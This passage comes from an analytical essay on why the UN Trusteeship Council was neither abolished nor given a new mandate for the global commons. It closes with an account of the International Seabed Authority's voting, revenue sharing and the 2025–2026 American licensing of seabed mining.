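Malta replied that the Council's legal powers had not run out, because Article 77 still allowed a state to place a dependent territory under trusteeship voluntarily. In 1994 the Council had also adopted, without a vote, rules that provided for future meetings, and Malta took this as an admission that the mandate was not exhausted. Neither argument is strong. No state had volunteered a colony in almost fifty years, and the Council had to provide for future meetings because it could not abolish itself. Sweden, though sympathetic to Malta, thought new trust territories were unlikely, and that other principal organs with a wider membership could apparently supervise any that did appear.

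Ecuador overstated the case when it said that decolonization was over. The United Nations yearbook for 1994 records decisions that year on St Helena and Tokelau, which Britain and New Zealand still administered as dependent territories. Neither territory had ever been under trusteeship, so neither was the Council's responsibility. The Council had completed its own task, which was much narrower than ending colonial rule.

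### Duplication and cost

Even Antigua and Barbuda, which had been a leading advocate of common heritage in the UN's debates on Antarctica and was active on environmental questions, objected that other bodies already did the work Malta proposed. It thought the work belonged to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and environmental matters and includes every member state. Anticipating the reply that the Trusteeship Council already existed, it argued that giving an old body functions that rightly belong to another is still expansion or duplication.

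Belarus said a repurposed Council would repeat the work of the UN Environment Programme and the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping. Even Nicaragua, which supported Malta, did so on the condition that the reformed Council not duplicate the work of other UN bodies.

Malta answered that the duplication already existed and that a coordinating Council would reduce it. Kofi Annan answered in his 1998 United Nations note that no existing forum served the purpose he had in mind.

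Later evidence supports Malta's diagnosis more than its remedy. In his 2005 plan for United Nations reform, *In Larger Freedom*, Annan reported that more than 400 regional and global environmental treaties were in force and called the machinery for monitoring them fragmented. The Second Committee had existed throughout, so Antigua and Barbuda had probably expected too much of it. But the treaties have different parties, and each set of parties can ignore outside advice. A new mandate for the Trusteeship Council would not have changed that unless states had also given the Council authority over the treaty bodies, which Malta had not requested.

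The same governments objected to the expense. Belarus said the Council's new functions would take considerable sums from a UN budget already in serious difficulty, and Antigua and Barbuda wanted greater efficiency at a time of severe financial constraints. Malta claimed that coordination would save money. None of the three gave a figure. The Assembly had approved about $2.6 billion for 1994 and 1995 together, so a modest secretariat for the Council would have been a small part of that budget, though the UN was struggling to pay for its existing work.

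Some developing countries suspected that the UN's shortage of money was partly deliberate. *A Commentary on "Renewing the United Nations"*, the South Centre's response to Annan's 1997 reforms, accused a few rich countries of trying to shrink the UN by applying a "steady financial tourniquet". The Centre, a research organization of developing countries, wrote it for the Group of 77, their main bloc at the UN. If the accusation was fair, governments that cited the shortage as a reason to avoid new work were accepting a problem that other governments had created.

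Cost is an objection only to giving the Council new work. The United States acknowledged that the Council, which it wanted to abolish, had no budget, so abolition would save almost nothing.

### Too narrow for environmental needs

New Zealand thought Malta's plan covered only a small part of what was wrong with the UN's environmental work. Factory pollution of a river within one country, for example, falls outside the global commons, as does the loss of farmland to desert. A Council for the commons would leave such problems to others, even though the same ministries and UN agencies often deal with both these problems and those of the commons.

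New Zealand wanted to start with the Commission on Sustainable Development, a UN body that followed up the 1992 Rio conference, and with a special session of the Assembly planned for June 1997. But Boutros-Ghali had reported in 1994 that governments were not adequately fulfilling the commitments on money and technology transfer that the Commission was trying to promote.

Supporters could answer the objection by widening the mandate. The South Centre, which welcomed the idea of a Council for the commons, advised developing countries to ask for trusteeship "in defence of the public good and public interest". But a Council responsible for the public interest in general would overlap with nearly every other UN body. No mandate seems likely to have satisfied both New Zealand, which wanted a broader reform, and Antigua and Barbuda, which objected to duplication.

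### Colonial rule and collapsed states

Belarus warned that many states associated the Council with the colonial past, but none of the former colonies that asked for abolition in 1996 gave this as a reason, and Colombia praised the Council for its role in decolonization. Lesotho, which Britain had ruled until 1966, wanted to keep the Council and described its record of promoting shared responsibility as beyond reproach. The Marshallese would disagree. Still, Lesotho's reply suggests that a former colony could be comfortable with the Council as guardian of the seabed or the atmosphere.

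A separate proposal in the 1990s to revive trusteeship for states whose governments had collapsed made the colonial objection much more serious. Some writers and diplomats supported the idea, and Malta included a version in its 1995 plan. The proposal had practical appeal because the UN was increasingly involved in rebuilding governments and had to improvise each time, whereas the trusteeship system offered a ready-made procedure, with annual reports and a right of petition.

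Article 78 of the UN Charter was a legal obstacle because it excludes UN members from the trusteeship system. The UN also managed without the Trusteeship Council in 1999, when the Security Council put Kosovo and East Timor under temporary UN administration by resolution. This supports Sweden's point that other UN organs could do similar work.

The political obstacle was greater. Most of the states considered for trusteeship were former colonies, such as Somalia, part of which had been a trust territory. Under the Charter's membership formula, their supervisors would mainly be the five permanent members of the Security Council, including Britain and France, once the two largest colonial powers. Trusteeship had also rested on the assumption that some peoples were not yet ready to govern themselves. Applying it to an independent country would take away a status its people had already won, often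 after a long struggle.

The South Centre was uneasy about what it saw as growing pressure from some rich countries for the UN to take responsibility for "failing" or "misbehaving" states of the South, while the conduct of the major powers remained beyond the UN's reach. The Centre supported a Council for the commons, so its objection was to outside control of countries and their people. Malta's plan had combined trusteeship of the commons with this kind of control, which made it easier for opponents to treat any revival of the Council as a return to colonial supervision.

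### Should abolition wait for a successor?

The United States made the most detailed case for abolition. It argued that deleting the Council from the Charter was a simple legal cleanup, while designing a new body would be complicated, politicized and slow. It said states should therefore consider the two questions separately, so that they could begin abolishing the Council at once and judge any proposal for a new body on its merits.

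The United States and New Zealand both pointed to the Charter's "enemy state" clauses as a model. These leftover provisions concern the countries that fought against the UN's founders in the Second World War, and the Assembly had called in December 1995 for their deletion.

Abolishing the Trusteeship Council would not stop anyone from proposing a guardian for the oceans. But Malta wanted a body of the same rank as the Council, and creating one after the Council had been deleted would require another Charter amendment. Lesotho thought that states could solve the constitutional problems of a new mandate as part of a general revision of the Charter, and Nicaragua also expected amendments.

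The United States made a weaker case for acting quickly than for separating the questions. It ended its reply by saying that the UN should consider the resulting amendment alongside others at the appropriate time. New Zealand also wanted to remove all the obsolete provisions in a single amendment. Neither government thought the matter urgent enough to want a separate amendment for the Council.

Italy agreed with Malta that abolishing the Council would disturb the balance of the Charter. It considered the Council's founding principles as fundamental as peace, justice and the sovereign equality of states, and urged particular caution.

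If the Charter's balance depended on an active Trusteeship Council, the 1994 suspension would already have upset it, yet neither government identified any resulting harm. It is unclear what the Council contributed to that balance if it only had to exist on paper.

### Leaving the Council as it is

Norway agreed that the Council had fulfilled its mandate but doubted that formally amending the Charter to remove it would achieve much. It suggested simplifying administrative procedures to avoid unnecessary meetings and reports. The French ambassador had likewise told the Security Council in November 1994 that states should think twice before amending the Charter to end the Council's legal existence. France had proposed the Council's new rules of procedure that May, recalling that the members also changed their rules in 1961, after the last African questions left the agenda.

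The case for dormancy is that abolishing the Council would take more effort than it is worth. It would require amending the Charter, which takes a great deal of diplomatic work, and would save almost no money and free almost no staff. A dormant Council also does no evident harm. It can't administer a country, impose a rule or spend a budget, and other UN bodies can take up environmental issues without its permission.

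The United States admitted that it was tempting to let the Council survive on paper, but rejected this as inertia and contrary to the spirit of reform. Iceland also wanted abolition, to reflect the UN's ability to adapt. They had a point, since an organization that cannot close a body whose work everyone agrees is finished will struggle to close one that still has defenders. But the benefit would be largely symbolic, and governments that wanted a more efficient UN had better places to start. Italy also disliked dormancy, but because it left the Council's potential unused.

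The Marshall Islands' request in December 2025 provides an argument for keeping the Council that nobody made in 1996. While the Council exists, people who lived under its supervision can ask it to answer for what it did. The General Assembly could also apologize for the nuclear tests, and its apology might carry more weight, but it would be speaking for another organ. This argument is modest, but it is more concrete than the prospect of new trust territories.

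Dormancy is easier to defend than abolition on practical grounds, although neither would provide the guardian that some governments think the global commons need.

### The decision to delete the Council

The 1996 replies did not lead to a decision. In 1998, the Special Committee on the Charter set aside one of its fifteen planned meetings for proposals about the Council but made no recommendation on them (United Nations, 1998). Abolition returned to the agenda a few years later as a small part of a much larger reform.

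In 2003 Annan appointed a High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, a group of senior former politicians and officials, to review how the UN dealt with dangers such as war and terrorism. In its December 2004 report, the panel recommended deleting Chapter XIII of the Charter, which established the Council. It credited the Council with helping the world emerge from colonialism, and said the UN should reject any attempt to return to colonialism's "mentalities and forms".

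The panel shared Belarus's 1996 worry about what the Council reminded people of, but it also worried about how someone might use the Council. It seems to have been rejecting trusteeship for collapsed states, although it did not name that idea. It gave no argument against a Council for the global commons.

Annan adopted the recommendation in March 2005 in his report *In Larger Freedom*, writing that the Council's work was "long since complete" and that states should delete Chapter XIII. This reversed his 1997 proposal to give the Council new work. He recalled other parts of his 1997 programme in the report, but did not mention that proposal in the paragraph on the Council.

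The reason he gave does not explain the change, because the Council's original work was just as complete in 1997. His chapter on the environment may offer a better explanation. He still thought that international environmental policy was badly coordinated, but he now wanted a more integrated structure "built on existing institutions", such as the UN Environment Programme. This left no obvious job for the Trusteeship Council. The panel's advice, only three months old, also gave him a reason to include abolition in his package. These are inferences, since Annan did not explain the reversal in the documents.

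UN News' *September 2005 summit offers 'once-in-a generation' chance for UN reform* (2005) reports that he told international business leaders before the summit, "I tried in 1997 to get it abolished and did not succeed," referring to the Council. The published record contradicts this, since he proposed in both 1997 and 1998 to reconstitute the Council. He may have meant that his plan would have ended the Council in its old form.

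On 16 September 2005, at a summit of world leaders in New York, the General Assembly adopted the United Nations' *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005). Paragraph 176 is the high point of the campaign for abolition. The leaders declared that "we should delete" Chapter XIII and the references to the Council in Chapter XII because the Council "no longer meets and has no remaining functions". They accepted Boutros-Ghali's recommendation eleven years after he made it, for the same reason most governments had given in 1996. They did not mention colonialism or the global commons.

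The wording, "we should", was weaker than the "we resolve to delete" that the leaders used in the next paragraph for the references to enemy states. A United Nations fact sheet issued that month listed both changes as part of a single "decision" to update the Charter. It also presented the end of the Council as marking the completion of the UN's role in decolonization, though Tokelau and St Helena were still dependent territories.

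The leaders also left alone most of Chapter XII, which sets out the trusteeship system. If governments had amended the Charter exactly as paragraph 176 proposed, they would have abolished the Council but kept the system it supervised. Anyone determined to revive trusteeship could still have tried through the General Assembly or the Security Council. Governments never made the amendment, and the Trusteeship Council still existed in 2021, when António Guterres suggested giving it a new purpose.

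## Why the Council was neither given a new task nor abolished

Two secretaries-general, in 1997 and 2021, proposed new work for the Trusteeship Council, and world leaders said in 2005 that they should delete it from the UN Charter. States have done neither. The usual explanation is that the Charter is very hard to amend. That difficulty is real, but it can't fully explain the inaction, because no government has ever brought an amendment on the Council to a vote in the General Assembly.

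### What an amendment requires

Under Article 108 of the United Nations Charter, two thirds of the members of the General Assembly must vote for an amendment. Two thirds of all UN members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), must then ratify it through their own constitutional procedures. The UN has 193 members, so an amendment needs 129 votes and then 129 ratifications.

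An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all member states, whereas the Assembly normally counts only the states that vote for or against. Suppose 120 states voted to delete the Council, five voted against, and 68 abstained or stayed away. An ordinary resolution would pass easily, but the amendment would fail by nine votes. An amendment can therefore fail through indifference alone, which matters here because only 19 of 185 governments sent the Secretary-General their views on the subject in 1996.

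No permanent member can veto a Charter amendment in the General Assembly, but any of them can block it afterwards by not ratifying it. They don't have to give a reason, and there is no deadline. In the United States, ratification would need the consent of two thirds of the senators present, and the Senate has never approved the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention.

States have adopted amendments on only three dates, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*.

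| Adopted | In force | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 December 1963 | 31 August 1965 | Security Council enlarged from 11 to 15 members, with nine votes needed for a decision where seven had been enough; Economic and Social Council enlarged from 18 to 27 |
| 20 December 1965 | 12 June 1968 | Security Council votes needed to call a Charter review conference raised from seven to nine |
| 20 December 1971 | 24 September 1973 | Economic and Social Council enlarged from 27 to 54 |

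All the amendments made to the UN Charter under Article 108 changed numbers of seats or votes. States have never used the article to create or abolish a principal organ, or to give one a new task.

Permanent members sometimes drop their opposition to a Charter amendment when enough other states care about the result. The 1963 amendments succeeded because dozens of newly independent countries wanted seats. France and the Soviet Union voted against enlarging the Security Council, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all four had ratified the change by the end of August 1965.

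The 1965 Charter amendment is the closest precedent for deleting the Trusteeship Council, because it mostly corrected outdated text. The Security Council had grown, but Article 109 still contained the old voting figure. Correcting it took two and a half years. States deliberately left the same figure in another paragraph of the article, because that paragraph set a procedure for 1955 and had already served its purpose.

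In its 1996 reply in the United Nations collection, the United States supported its claim that a new mandate would require a major Charter amendment by listing the provisions that mention the Council or the trusteeship system. These include Article 7, which names the principal organs; Articles 16, 18 and 24, on the work of the General Assembly and the Security Council; a clause of Article 73, on other dependent territories; all of Chapters XII and XIII; and Articles 98 and 101, on the Secretary-General and the staff.

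The list overstates the difficulty. If the Council kept its name, Articles 7, 98 and 101 could stay as they are. States would mainly need to rewrite the articles on its powers, its membership and what it may supervise. Abolishing the Council and the trusteeship system would affect every provision on the list but leave little to negotiate. Creating a new Council would take more negotiation because states would have to agree on every power and every seat.

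### Readings that would avoid an amendment

De Marco and Bartolo hoped that states could reinterpret the Council's mandate without rewriting it. One possible argument is that the word "areas" in the United Nations Charter could include the deep seabed. Article 85 gives the Assembly, with the Council's help, the UN's functions under trusteeship agreements "for all areas not designated as strategic". The Law of the Sea Convention calls the deep seabed "the Area", and nobody has designated it as strategic.

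Under Article 82, a strategic area is all or part of a trust territory, so the areas not designated as strategic also lie within trust territories. Article 75 limits the trusteeship system to territories that states place under it by agreement. Nobody has made such an agreement for the seabed or the atmosphere, and it is hard to see which governments would be the "states directly concerned" that must negotiate one under Article 79. The system also aims to prepare inhabitants for self-government, and the seabed has no inhabitants.

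Malta relied on a clause of Article 77 that lets states volunteer territories for trusteeship. The clause can still be used, but only by a state responsible for administering the territory, and no state administers the high seas or the atmosphere. At most, it could produce a very small trusteeship. Norway, for example, could in theory volunteer Bouvet Island, an uninhabited, ice-covered dependency and nature reserve in the South Atlantic, and name the UN itself as the administering authority, under the Council's supervision.

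Article 87 lets the Council take "other actions" besides reading reports, hearing petitions and arranging visits, but these actions must conform to the terms of the trusteeship agreements.

A purely advisory role is easier to defend, because the Council works under the Assembly's authority, the Assembly can ask it to meet, and a discussion of the oceans binds nobody. If the Assembly requested the Council's advice on overfishing by resolution, and three of the Council's five members were willing to give it, it is not obvious who could stop them.

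The Charter's text still counts against giving the Council a new task. Article 66 requires the Economic and Social Council to take on other functions the Assembly assigns it. Chapter XIII, which covers the Trusteeship Council, has no such clause, which suggests that the drafters did not expect the Assembly to give it unrelated work.

States sometimes let practice override the text of the UN Charter. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of all five permanent members for important Security Council decisions, yet the Security Council has long let decisions pass when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted this in 1971. This worked because the permanent members went along with it. The General Assembly could probably give the Trusteeship Council an advisory role by resolution if no major power objected, but the United States insisted in 1996 that a new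 mandate needed a Charter amendment, and Russia took a similar position two years later.

### Who would sit on a revived Council

If states revived the Council without amending the United Nations Charter, Article 86 would still determine its membership. Because no trust territories remain, the Council would have no elected seats. The five permanent members of the Security Council would therefore be the only trustees of the oceans and the atmosphere, and any three of them could take a decision, while the other 188 UN members would have no vote.

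Malta's idea that agencies such as the Seabed Authority were the new administrators would not add seats to the Council, because Article 86 gives seats only to UN member states. Administration of a territory by the UN itself would not add a seat either. The Assembly elects members only when administering states outnumber the permanent members that administer nothing, so six states besides the five permanent members would have to take on trust territories before the Assembly could elect anyone. The Council would then have twelve members, one of them elected.

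Most developing countries would have found it hard to accept a Trusteeship Council made up only of the Security Council's five permanent members as trustee of the global commons. In its 1997 brief for the Group of 77, the South Centre warned against letting nationals of those five countries dominate even the Secretary-General's internal management group.

Changing the Council's membership would require amending Article 86, and states would have to negotiate who gets a seat. They have argued over who should sit on the Security Council since the early 1990s without agreeing. Supporters of a new role can avoid an amendment only by keeping the current membership, which most states would reject.

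Jeffrey Laurenti of the United Nations Association of the USA, a private group that supports the UN, reviewed Kofi Annan's reforms in 1997. He wrote that if the Charter needed amending anyway, "one may as well create a body tailored to the need". He also doubted that Charter status would bring the environment more attention, because he thought UN bodies get attention when the media care about their subject. He said Annan's proposal for the Council would probably be a "slow starter", and the Council was never given a new task.

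### How Annan's proposal disappeared

Annan published his reform programme in July 1997, including the plan to make the Council a forum on the global environment and common areas. In December the General Assembly approved several of his other reforms in a resolution. According to the United Nations catalogue, it also invited him to elaborate on a few ideas, including the new concept of trusteeship, a special Millennium Assembly in 2000, and a commission to examine whether the Charter needed amending. The Assembly thus postponed a decision on trusteeship, though not necessarily out of hostility, because the Millennium Assembly was on the same list and went ahead.

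Annan elaborated on the proposal in a short note of 31 March 1998. In it he expected the Assembly to review the matter "at a later date" and passed the proposal to a task force on the environment and human settlements. The task force was chaired by Klaus Töpfer, a former German environment minister who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

The task force first met the day after the date on Annan's note and delivered its report eleven weeks later. Annan sent the report to the Assembly as an annex to the United Nations' *Environment and human settlements* (1998). The task force's 21 members included Maurice Strong, the adviser to Annan who, according to Laurenti, particularly liked the idea of converting the Council. They also included a diplomat from Antigua and Barbuda, which had opposed that idea in 1996, and Norway's environment minister, whose government had preferred to leave the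 Council dormant. The task force's terms of reference concerned UNEP and the UN's other environmental work, and did not mention the Council.

The last section of their report, "Possible role of a reconstituted United Nations Trusteeship Council", is four paragraphs long and contains no opinion on what that role should be. The members restated Annan's proposal, described his plans for the Millennium Assembly, and noted that UNEP's Governing Council was also about to review environmental institutions. They then recommended holding a two-day environment forum just before the Governing Council's next session. The forum would suggest ideas to the Governing Council and the Millennium Assembly, including ideas about the Trusteeship Council's possible future role.

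Töpfer confirmed at a press briefing on 1 July that the task force had made no final recommendation on the Council, and he stressed the advantage of flexibility, according to a United Nations (1998) summary. He described the report as evolutionary, not revolutionary, and thought this gave its recommendations the best chance of being implemented.

When Annan presented the report to the Assembly in October, he summarized its last section under the heading "Future initiatives". He described the consultations and the forum but left out the Trusteeship Council. He had not withdrawn the idea, since his March note was also before the Assembly. But he endorsed the task force's recommendations as a whole and made no case for his own proposal in the main text.

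The task force had meanwhile found another way to provide much of what Annan wanted from the Trusteeship Council. He had complained that the UN lacked a high-level forum on the global environment. The task force proposed that environment ministers meet every year, using UNEP's Governing Council as their forum. It also proposed opening the Governing Council to every state and creating a group of UN agencies under Töpfer to coordinate their work. Because the Governing Council was a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly, none of this required amending the UN Charter. The Assembly approved the ministerial forum and the coordinating group in 1999, and opened the Governing Council to all UN members in 2012.

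The Assembly had already put off the trusteeship proposal from its previous session when it discussed the package between 23 and 25 November 1998. On the opening day South Africa, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, the Group of 77 and China, asked for open negotiations on all the remaining reforms without "any imposed time frame", according to a United Nations (1998) press release. Many developing countries had felt rushed by Annan's reforms. Their request removed any pressure to decide the Council's future, although it was not aimed at the Council.

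Fifteen delegations spoke on the last afternoon, but only four discussed trusteeship, according to the United Nations (1998) account of the meeting. Russia found the plan "rather arguable". It said states would in effect be eliminating one principal organ and creating another, which they could not do by slightly adjusting the Charter. It also expected the new body to duplicate the work of others, and thought calling it a high-level council implied that other intergovernmental organizations would be subordinate to it. Mexico said the existing regimes for the environment and shared areas worked reasonably well and could make any necessary adjustments themselves.

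The Philippines wanted the Assembly to consider the proposal thoroughly. Cameroon, which had been under trusteeship, agreed with Annan that growing interdependence called for common trusteeship. But it wanted states to examine the legal and political implications and any overlap with other bodies.

Other delegations were more interested in UNEP. Ivers (1998) summarized the three days in *ENB Informal Briefing Note* for people who follow environmental negotiations, and did not mention the Trusteeship Council. The delegates quoted in the note argued about how often ministers should meet, what a larger Governing Council would cost, and whether treaty secretariats should share offices.

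The task force had hoped governments might take up the question at the Millennium Summit. In their declaration of September 2000, leaders promised to reform the Security Council and strengthen the General Assembly, the Economic and Social Council and the International Court of Justice, but they did not mention the Trusteeship Council. Although nobody had formally rejected Annan's proposal, no group of states had taken it up.

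### The 2021 offer and later reform plans

António Guterres's suggestion that the Council could speak for future generations had a similar fate. When he set out his plans in more detail in March 2023, he favoured a new intergovernmental body, such as a commission for future generations. The Assembly could create such a commission without amending the Charter.

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future on 22 September 2024. In its chapter on global governance, they again promised to reform the Security Council and strengthen the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council, but gave the Trusteeship Council no new role. In an annexed declaration on future generations, they noted Guterres's plan for a special envoy and agreed to review progress at a meeting in 2028. The analyst had correctly predicted in 2021 that an envoy was the more likely outcome.

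Guterres launched another reform process, UN80, in March 2025, when the UN was again short of money. It covers savings, a review of the tasks that states have given the Secretariat, and possible mergers and other changes among UN bodies. A Secretary-General can propose such changes but cannot alter the Charter. Abolishing the Trusteeship Council would also save little, because it has no budget.

A Charter review conference could deal with the Trusteeship Council directly. Under Article 109, two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one, and no permanent member can veto that decision. The Assembly decided in 1955 that a conference should take place at an appropriate time, but none has. Campaigners have recently revived the idea, and in September 2024 Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the Assembly that the Charter should be comprehensively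 revised. He wanted the Economic and Social Council, not the Trusteeship Council, to become the main forum on sustainable development and climate change.

A conference would also leave the hardest step, ratification, unchanged. Its proposals would take effect only after two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, had ratified them. A conference might still help by letting states bargain over many amendments at once. A government indifferent to the Trusteeship Council could then accept the Council's removal, or a new mandate for it, in return for something that government wanted.

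### The "enemy state" clauses

The Charter contains three references to the "enemy states" of the Second World War. One is in Article 77, among the rules on trusteeship, and the others are in Articles 53 and 107, which exempt action against those countries from some of the Charter's normal limits. In December 1995 the Assembly declared, by 155 votes to none with three abstentions, that it intended to start the procedure for deleting these references. Leaders made a similar promise in 2005, but the references remain in the Charter.

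Malta's campaign and France's wish to keep options open may have slowed efforts to abolish the Council in the 1990s. But other provisions with no declared defenders have lasted just as long, which suggests that the Council did not need defenders to survive.

It is harder to say whether the clauses survived because amendments are difficult or because nobody cared enough to start one. Indifference is probably not the full answer. Japan, a large country, has long wanted the clauses removed and has almost universal support on paper, but it has still not obtained an amendment. It has a strong reason to want one. In November 2025, during a quarrel over Taiwan, China's embassy in Tokyo publicly cited the clauses against Japan, which replied that they were obsolete.

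The Council may have survived partly because governments prefer to make several Charter amendments together, as New Zealand and the United States proposed in 1996. In practice, abolishing it has had to wait for an agreement on enlarging the Security Council, which would also need an amendment and is much harder to negotiate. This delay can't explain why the Council received no new task, however, because states never agreed to give it one.

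### The Human Rights Council

At the same 2005 summit, leaders resolved to create a Human Rights Council. The General Assembly did so six months later, on 15 March 2006, by an ordinary resolution. It passed by 170 votes to 4, with three abstentions, and the United States was among those against. American opposition could have blocked the new body permanently if creating it had required a Charter amendment under Article 108.

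The Human Rights Council is a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly, which elects its 47 members. It reviews the record of every UN member in turn, receives complaints, and appoints experts who visit countries with the government's consent. These powers resemble those of the old Trusteeship Council, which examined reports, accepted petitions and sent visiting missions. The Assembly could therefore have created a similar body for the global commons, with a broad membership, at any time since de Marco's speech in 1991. The amendment rules explain why it was difficult to give this role to the Trusteeship Council, but they do not explain why no other body has been given it.

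The comparison has limits. The Human Rights Council replaced a commission that had existed since 1946, so it inherited staff, procedures and many human rights treaties to judge governments by. A guardian of the commons would have had fewer agreed rules to apply. Many governments also thought the old commission had become an embarrassment, which made it harder to do nothing.

The Human Rights Council also can't order a state to do anything, and the United States withdrew from it in 2018. Its example suggests that a resolution could create a commons body to examine and criticize governments. But if the body controlled access to a resource or collected money from its use, states would normally have to create it by treaty, as they did with the Seabed Authority.

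### Which explanation fits

Abolition and a new task failed for different reasons. Abolition had wide support by 2005, and the 1965 amendment shows that states can correct the Charter's text when they want to. But that amendment corrected a voting rule that someone might have needed, whereas deleting the Trusteeship Council would change nothing in practice. Deletion would still require 129 ratifications, many of them through parliaments with more urgent business. The high threshold and the lack of harm in waiting together explain well why the Council was not abolished, though neither would necessarily have been enough alone. If states ever amend the Charter to enlarge the Security Council, they will probably remove the Trusteeship Council in the same set of amendments.

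The proposals for a new task never had comparable support. Only three governments firmly backed one in 1996, and on the last day of the 1998 debate Cameroon was the only speaker to argue for Annan's version. The reasons for this weak support depended on how strong a Council people had in mind.

A Council with power to coordinate other bodies would have taken authority from governments and from the treaty organizations they controlled, and Russia objected to this. Laurenti also noted that the idea of common areas could still provoke fierce ideological resistance in some quarters, citing the American struggle over the Law of the Sea. Governments rarely admit that they are reluctant to give up authority, so there is little direct evidence for this explanation, but it fits the fact that each later proposal was more modest.

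A Council that only held discussions threatened nobody, so competition from other bodies better explains why states did not adopt this version of the proposal. They could hold the same discussions elsewhere, and after 1999 they had a forum for environment ministers that required no Charter amendment. Mexico made this argument openly, and the task force's proposals had the same effect.

Rich and poor countries were both divided among themselves. The South Centre had welcomed Annan's plan, while Mexico, then also a developing country with a long record of supporting international law, thought it unnecessary. Among rich countries, Sweden was sympathetic but the United States was not. The Council had potential allies in every region, but there were never enough governments that both wanted a stronger guardian of the commons and thought the Council was worth the trouble of amending the UN Charter.

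## What existing trustees of the commons have managed to protect

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea came into force on 16 November 1994, fifteen days after the Trusteeship Council suspended its operations. The convention gave the deep seabed a trustee, the International Seabed Authority in Kingston, Jamaica. The case for giving the Trusteeship Council a similar role depends partly on whether any international trustee can protect a shared resource from a state able to exploit it. The Authority is the closest thing to a test of this. Since 2025 the United States, which never joined the treaty, has been preparing to license mining in the area the Authority oversees.

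### What the Authority holds in trust

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea comes closer to a private trust than any of the plans for the Trusteeship Council did, because it gives the International Seabed Authority legal control of something that belongs to somebody else. Under Article 137, in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, all rights in the resources of the international seabed ("the Area") belong to "mankind as a whole", and the Authority acts on mankind's behalf. States may not recognise a claim to any part of the Area by another state or a company.

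The Authority controls mining and little else. It must protect marine life from the effects of mining, but it does not regulate fishing or shipping in the water above. It has power only over the states that joined the treaty and the companies they sponsor. It has 172 members, including the European Union, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report on its latest session, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

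### Contracts and votes

A company that wants to explore the seabed needs a member state to sponsor it and usually has to identify an area big enough for two mines of similar value. The International Seabed Authority reserves one half for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its mining arm, which is meant to work directly for mankind. The company explores the other half under a 15-year contract, which the Authority can extend by up to five years at a time.

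A technical commission of 41 experts examines each application before the Authority's own council of 36 states decides. If the commission recommends approval, the council must approve the application unless two thirds of those voting reject it, including a majority in each of four voting groups. Three of the groups have only four members each: large consumers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters. The council's other developing countries form the fourth. If all four investors vote, two of them can block an application's rejection even when the other 34 states oppose the application.

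The regulations for commercial mining and the formula for sharing its proceeds need consensus, so any one of the 36 can block them. The Authority can therefore grant a contract much more easily than it can agree on the rules miners must follow. It had 21 exploration contracts in force in March 2026, but when states met that July, they were still negotiating the third revision of a consolidated draft of the mining rules. They had not settled the environmental limits, how to define a sponsoring state's control over a company, or how to charge miners for environmental damage.

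Nauru tried to speed up the process in 2021 by invoking a clause that gave states two years to finish the rules. The states missed the deadline. The clause lets a company apply for a mining contract anyway, but none had done so by October 2026, according to *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026), a Mongabay analysis in The Maritime Executive.

### What the Authority has shared

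The treaty requires states to share the financial benefits of seabed mining fairly, with particular regard for developing countries. De Marco observed in his 1999 lecture that the riches expected from the deep had "failed to materialize". Nobody has yet mined the seabed commercially, so states have shared no mining revenue.

The Authority has shared some knowledge through its contractors, which train people from developing countries and contribute to a database on the deep sea. In the latest reporting year, 11 contractors provided training places. Money, however, has gone to the Authority from its members and contractors. Its budget for 2027 and 2028 is $30.7 million, of which less than $800,000 is for the Enterprise. Forty-nine members are at least two years behind with their contributions, and only 85 members sent representatives to the 2026 assembly.

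States are mainly considering whether to divide any future revenue among themselves by a formula or put it into a "common heritage fund" that would pay for approved projects. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the Pew Charitable Trusts, which wants a pause on mining, warned that applying to a fund could feel very different from receiving money "as of right". The Authority's finance committee is due to compare the two approaches for the council in 2027.

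The Authority may have little revenue to divide, because the treaty also provides for helping developing countries whose mines lose business to seabed mining. At the July session Oceans North, a conservation group, cited an economic study that estimated losses on land at $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the Authority's likely revenue. The estimate depends on metal prices and on how much mining takes place, and Oceans North is wary of the industry. But if it is even roughly right, the Authority could spend its whole income on compensation. States have not yet agreed how to elect the commission that would assess these losses.

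### The American challenge

In 1994, governments adopted an agreement that rewrote much of the seabed regime to satisfy the United States and other rich countries. The agreement created the voting groups that protect consumers and investors. The Clinton administration signed it, but the United States has not joined the regime. Members still keep a place open for the United States on the Authority's council. When they elected part of the council in July 2026, Italy took its seat on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined.

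Congress had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980. It allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American oceans agency, to license companies to mine in international waters. Congress intended it as a stopgap until the United States joined a treaty, and one of the law's stated purposes was to set up a fund to share revenue with other countries. The law was little used for decades.

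On 24 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing under this law. Officials appear to have added the paragraphs on international waters to the order after lobbying by The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, according to ASIL Insights (2025), a series on international law. Within days the firm's American subsidiary applied for two exploration licences and a commercial mining permit in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, where lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the sea floor.

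Other companies followed. In June 2026, for example, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. said that its application had passed NOAA's check for "substantial compliance" (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). By October, the areas in the zone that companies held or wanted under American law were about half as large as those the Authority had designated for mining there, according to the analysis in The Maritime Executive. Some of these areas overlap. In July, African governments complained that American applications covered about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed that the Authority had reserved for the Enterprise.

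The American government argues that the seabed rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea are a contract among the states that joined it. Its delegation told the International Seabed Authority's assembly in July 2025 that seabed mining was "a lawful use of the high seas open to all states", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). China, supported by Brazil and France, replied that the common heritage principle was widely recognised.

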